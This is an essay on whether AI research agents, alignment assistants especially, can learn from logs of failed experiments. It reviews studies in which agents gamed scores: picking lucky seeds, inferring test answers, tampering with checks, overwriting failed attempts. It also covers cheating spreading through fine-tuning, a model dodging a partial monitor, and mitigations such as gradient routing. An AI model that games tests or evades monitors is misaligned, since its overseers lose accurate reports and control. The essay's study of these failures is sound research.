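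A much larger archive became public in November 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks. The archive includes the papers, code, data, reviews and chat logs, and a ledger links 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so the archive has far more negative results than most journals.

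The numbers in the archive are more reliable than the agents' explanations. In audits, recalculating headline results from the saved files reproduced every claim tested. But 68% of the 552 abstracts with null results treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. In one case, a limit on the agents' model access caused thousands of errors, which the agents plotted as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A model trained on the abstracts would learn these mistakes, while a developer who started from the code and data could reclassify the failures.

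That classification would probably require running the code. Reviewers that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. When an agent turned reviewers' major criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data, the results overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases.

### Cost, confidentiality and tidied logs

Storing logs takes little effort, but explaining failures and running rejected options can take a lot. If each decision has one runner-up that needs as many resources as the chosen experiment, a lottery that runs the runner-up with probability 0.1 adds about 10% to the budget. Diagnosing every crash would add more, so a laboratory might save detailed diagnoses for failures that would change what it does next. For human researchers, Air Street Press prefers ten minutes of honest reflection per decision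 to an hour of writing for show.

Confidentiality may be harder to overcome. A record of a dead end can save a competitor months of work while bringing its owner little in return. Lee leaves open how to deal with intellectual property and competitive risk. Companies can instead keep their records private. *Metacognitive Steering* (2026), for example, describes a proprietary dataset of scientists' interventions in long research projects with an AI system. Private records could improve a company's own models, but outsiders could not check how the company classified the failures or which projects it left out.

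People also tend to tidy their records once somebody scores them. Air Street Press points to electronic laboratory notebooks that scientists fill in afterwards to satisfy the rules. Similarly, if developers rewarded an agent for accurate forecasts, it could propose only experiments with predictable results. In one of the 936 agent-run studies, a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

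An append-only log, which allows new entries but no changes to old ones, makes this kind of tidying harder. Wang's agents used one, with separate entries for the question, the experiment, the finding and the decision. But an agent can still leave an inconvenient run out of such a log. To prevent this, the software that launches the experiments could write the log, saving the code, time and raw output of every run before the agent interprets the result.

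## Does the case hold for alignment research?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and to find out whether they do. An alignment research assistant is an AI system that does part of this work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of agents that raise models' scores on alignment tests, build test environments and monitor other models for bad behavior. People still set most of the goals and judge what the results mean.

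Some assistants also help with planning. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains a model to read an alignment research proposal and plan the best first experiment, which must take about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 critiques each plan using its own research taste, so the model learns from Claude's opinion of the plan rather than from an experimental result.

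Training on failed explorations requires a way to tell which explorations failed. A program can do this for some alignment problems, but for others even experts disagree about whether an exploration failed.

### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents at Anthropic the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model, with half a billion weights, labelled which of two chat replies was better, and the strong model, with 4 billion weights, had to learn from those unreliable labels.

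The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

score = (student trained on weak labels − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a method that gets the student to 75% scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for a total of about $18,000.

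The agents made faster progress and reached a higher score when each began with a different, loosely worded direction. Without these assignments, they soon settled on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions. They also did badly when given a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of these ideas sounded principled but failed, and the agents committed computing to them that they would otherwise have redirected after early negative results.

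A later study found less benefit from assigned directions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five agents work on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Each agent read a literature survey and the team's results, ranked a few candidate methods, and wrote up its top choice before training anything. Thirty runs that started from an experienced researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving the five agents in a team different human ideas didn't help either.

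The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven problems for which people submitted ideas. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts.

These results provide little evidence about research judgment because the experiments were so short. Chen and colleagues allowed about 30 minutes of training per method, so an agent could try many directions instead of choosing well among them. Wen and colleagues themselves question whether agents need taste or just diversity.

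### What the agents did with failed ideas

Agents in both studies posted their findings to a shared forum. Wen and colleagues also preferred agents that diagnose failures over an evolutionary search that uses only the score. If a method fails because its training became unstable, the search may abandon that whole line of research, while an agent can read the training log, change a setting and try again.

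Chen and colleagues tested how much the forum helped on sycophancy. The agents closed 23.3% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score with the forum, and 17.1% without it. The researchers ran each version only once, and the forum held successes and working code as well as failures, so the difference may have little to do with failures.

Wen and colleagues recommend training future agents on their agents' logs, which record every dead end by default, but neither study tried this.

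Their attempts to transfer methods show that such a log would need to include doubts about a result as well as the result itself. Of two methods found on the chat data, one also worked on math and coding, and the other worked on math but not coding. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it gained 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect they drew out the model's preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. If the log recorded only "failed at production scale", readers wouldn't learn of that doubt. Some directions that failed on the small models might also work on more capable ones.

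The methods Chen and colleagues tested transferred better. For all ten problems, the leading method improved on the original model in a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on larger models. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, but the score covered only the same ten problems.

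### When experts cannot agree that a direction failed

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding which research directions deserve resources.

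The weak-to-strong problem has a fairly clear measure of success. If a new method scores 0.10 on fresh questions, it has done worse than the existing methods, and anyone with the models and data can check the result.

Suppose an agent tests a way of making a model more honest, and the share of lies on an honesty test falls from 30% to 3%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognize the test, or stopped telling the kind of lie the test contains while still telling others. If the share had stayed at 30%, the method might have failed, or the test might have been counting honest mistakes as lies. Experts could disagree about either result, and developers can't settle it by putting an advanced model in a position to do serious harm and watching what it does.

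A flawed test can make most recorded successes false. Suppose agents try 100 methods, of which 20 make models more honest. The test passes 18 of those 20, but it also passes 24 of the 80 that don't help. The log therefore contains 42 successes, 57% of them false. A second test with the same error rates but independent mistakes would reduce the false share to about 31%. If the second test makes the same mistakes as the first, all 42 methods could pass again. Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of shared error to be common, because studies reuse methods and assumptions, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

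In this example, the failures are much more reliable than the successes, since only two of the 58 methods recorded as failures really work. That would favor training on failures, but this result depends on the test being too generous. A test that mistook honest errors for lies could reject many good methods.

Training a model to predict results does not solve the problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict the results of honesty tests learns only as much about honesty as the tests measure. It could become very good at finding methods that pass a bad test.

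Scientists in other fields often correct such mistakes through further experiments, as physicists did when they gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible ether. In alignment, developers might release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake. The record of an alignment experiment should therefore include, in addition to the six fields, the reasons for trusting the measure and each expert's verdict when experts disagree.

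### Honest failures discarded and cheating kept

Even crisp problems can produce false successes through reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score. The weak-to-strong agents exploited accidental patterns in the data, selected lucky random seeds and used the scoring system to infer some of the test answers. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%) of the 1,601 runs they monitored. In most of those 39, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

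A success filter keeps a run that cheated its way to a high score and discards an honest run that found no effect. Cheating runs make up the largest share of the filtered data on hard problems, because fewer runs succeed honestly. Suppose 24 of 1,000 runs score well by cheating. They make up about 6% of the filtered data if another 400 runs succeed honestly, but 37.5% if only 40 do.

Even a much smaller share can do harm. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a version of the Countdown puzzle that a model can pass either by solving the problem or by tampering with the check. They collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. In about 1.2% of those, the model had cheated without being asked to.

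Reinforcement learning alone led two of eight smaller models to cheat. After fine-tuning on the filtered attempts, others began to cheat too, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually did so on more than 96% of problems. Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated. The cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38%.

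Removing the cheating attempts before fine-tuning kept cheating close to zero and gave the best honest performance, with about 78% of problems solved. But this requires a reliable way to check each answer, and fine-tuning on poorly filtered runs can be worse than not fine-tuning at all. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), a model's true success rate fell from 19.6% to 15.4% after fine-tuning on runs chosen by a less accurate cheating detector. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen runs gave 15.9%.

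### What models learn from a record of cheating

Keeping every run preserves honest failures but also cheating. Loss masking helps only if somebody has found the cheating steps. A model that predicts scores accurately will forecast a high score for a successful cheat, so an agent that follows its forecasts could be steered toward cheating unless the record also includes a sounder measure.

Training on a trace can encourage cheating even if the agent in the trace decides against it. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test, along with instructions that encouraged it to pass by any means. They then trained the model on only the honest solutions, without those instructions. Afterward it cheated more than before, and nearly as much as a model trained in the ordinary way on only cheating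 solutions.

The likely reason is that the honest solutions came with reasoning about the tests. About a third of the traces stated an intention to pass the tests, and a fifth noticed that a test was wrong. Training on the same solutions with the original instructions left in place reduced cheating. The researchers confirmed the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. The result still suggests that developers should check the reasoning in a trace as well as its outcome, especially when an agent has struggled with a problem for a long time.

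Training a model on descriptions of cheating can also change how often it cheats. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents that discussed cheating but contained no examples of it. Documents claiming that Claude often cheats raised one model's rate of cheating from 4.1% to 7.2%, and documents claiming that it never does lowered the rate to 2.9%. Later training of the kind used for real products removed the worst effects. The documents repeatedly made claims about Claude's character, so an ordinary note that a past run had cheated would probably have less effect.

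Learning to cheat can also lead to other bad behavior. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used reinforcement learning to train a 70-billion-parameter model on programming problems that rewarded cheating. The resulting models behaved worse in unrelated simulations, including one where they could frame a colleague for misconduct. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that bad behavior spread less when GPT-4o was trained to imitate cheating traces. GPT-4o scored 0% on the main test of wider misalignment, but a pattern of internal activity linked to a toxic persona became stronger. The two studies used different models and tests, so they don't establish that imitation is safer than reinforcement learning.

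### Ways to limit the damage

A penalty works well when developers can detect all the cheating. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle, cheating required changing a file, which a program could detect. Penalties reduced cheating while honest performance continued to improve. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that recognized only one form of cheating in a similar puzzle. The model gave up that form and used another on about 26% of problems, so anyone relying on the monitor could have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

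In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting, then remove the instruction afterwards. They want the model to associate cheating with the instruction rather than with its normal behavior. Jose and Stastny found that their models still learned to cheat but behaved about as well in the unrelated simulations as models that had never learned to. However, they cite another 2026 replication that found no measurable benefit. In the puzzle experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, inoculation nearly eliminated cheating once the instruction was removed, but honest performance recovered only partly.

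Jose and Stastny also tried to provide this protection in advance, by training the model on documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model seemed to accept this view, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models trained without the documents. A model's statements about a failure are therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from examples of that failure.

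Ward and colleagues propose gradient routing, which doesn't require the monitor to find every case. They add two sets of new weights to a model. Runs that the monitor flags as cheating change only one set, while all other runs change both. After training, developers delete the set that learned from the flagged runs, hoping to remove most of the cheating with it.

One experiment applied gradient routing to agent traces from programming tasks. Half of the traces contained cheating, but only a fifth of those were labeled. Removing the labeled traces from a set of 1,000 would leave 900, of which 400 (44%) would still contain cheating. The model trained with gradient routing never cheated on 99 new tasks, even when its instructions urged it to. Under the same instructions, the original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30% of the tasks. The model trained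 with gradient routing also solved about as many tasks honestly as the one trained on perfectly filtered data.

Without those instructions, the advantage was much less clear. Most methods, including one that trained the model away from the labelled cheating, led to cheating on fewer than about 5% of tasks, though filtering with the incomplete labels led to more. Ward and colleagues trained only one model with each method, and they chose the labelled traces at random. A real monitor would tend to miss particular kinds of cheating, which could make the method less effective.

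### Earlier collections of alignment research

People tried to assemble training data for alignment research before agents could produce it. In 2022, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected papers, forum posts and other writing on alignment for *Researching Alignment Research*. Their summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, reports that the field was growing quickly and that a classifier trained on the collection could find relevant articles they had missed. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes the five research areas they identified, which range from theoretical foundations to AI governance.

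The collection still exists as StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, which contains between 10,000 and 100,000 documents. Volunteers maintain the software that gathers them, but by August 2024 nobody had uploaded new data for about nine months. StampyAI also warns anyone training a model on the dataset that posts from the forum LessWrong give too much weight to doom and existential risk.

Its more basic limitation is that it consists of finished documents. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research*, a forum post, argues that an AI system would learn to do this research more easily from records of people doing it.

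The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to record thinking directly, but from writers rather than researchers. MIRI (2021) offered a bounty of more than $1 million for long interactive stories annotated with the thoughts behind each passage. It wanted to train models that reveal more of their inner workings. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* announced the end of the project.

Automated researchers now produce the kind of record these efforts lacked. Kirchner worked on both of Anthropic's studies. In the second, agents had to describe each method in a document that they could not change after seeing the result. But those records cover only problems with a computable score, so the selective labels problem applies to whole research questions. A model trained on these records could learn to favor alignment problems that are easy to measure.

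### Would better judgment also speed up capabilities research?

A model that is better at choosing experiments could also help capabilities research, which tries to make AI systems more powerful. Bowkis and colleagues explain that capabilities research might benefit more than alignment research because its goals are usually easier to measure, so researchers can train a model, test it and try again. Records of those experiments would also have more reliable labels, which would make them better training data.

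Chen and colleagues share part of this concern. Some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing a fix could take many long runs, and alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities. But they propose better research judgment as a remedy. They want forecasters that predict whether a fix will work before anyone tests it, and agents that can choose what to try first and when to stop an experiment. These skills are most useful when each experiment takes a long time.

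Wen and colleagues argue that alignment has more promising directions than people to pursue them. If agents took over the well-specified problems, researchers could spend their time on vaguer and riskier ones. But some of this work also has commercial uses. The production test of their method used data about which replies people find helpful, so a real gain could have improved an ordinary chatbot.

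One response is to keep such work private. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee explains that the institute made its research closed by default years ago because it feared speeding progress toward superintelligence. But keeping alignment logs private would do little to slow capabilities research now, because several groups already train agents on records of ordinary machine-learning experiments. It would also keep outside researchers from learning which alignment methods and tests had failed.

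The balance depends largely on whether judgment learned from problems with clear scores carries over to problems without them. If it does not, capabilities research will get most of the benefit. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this by giving agents the notes, code and meeting records from partway through completed projects and comparing how well they and human researchers continue the work. The projects would have to be recent enough that the agents had not seen the results in training.
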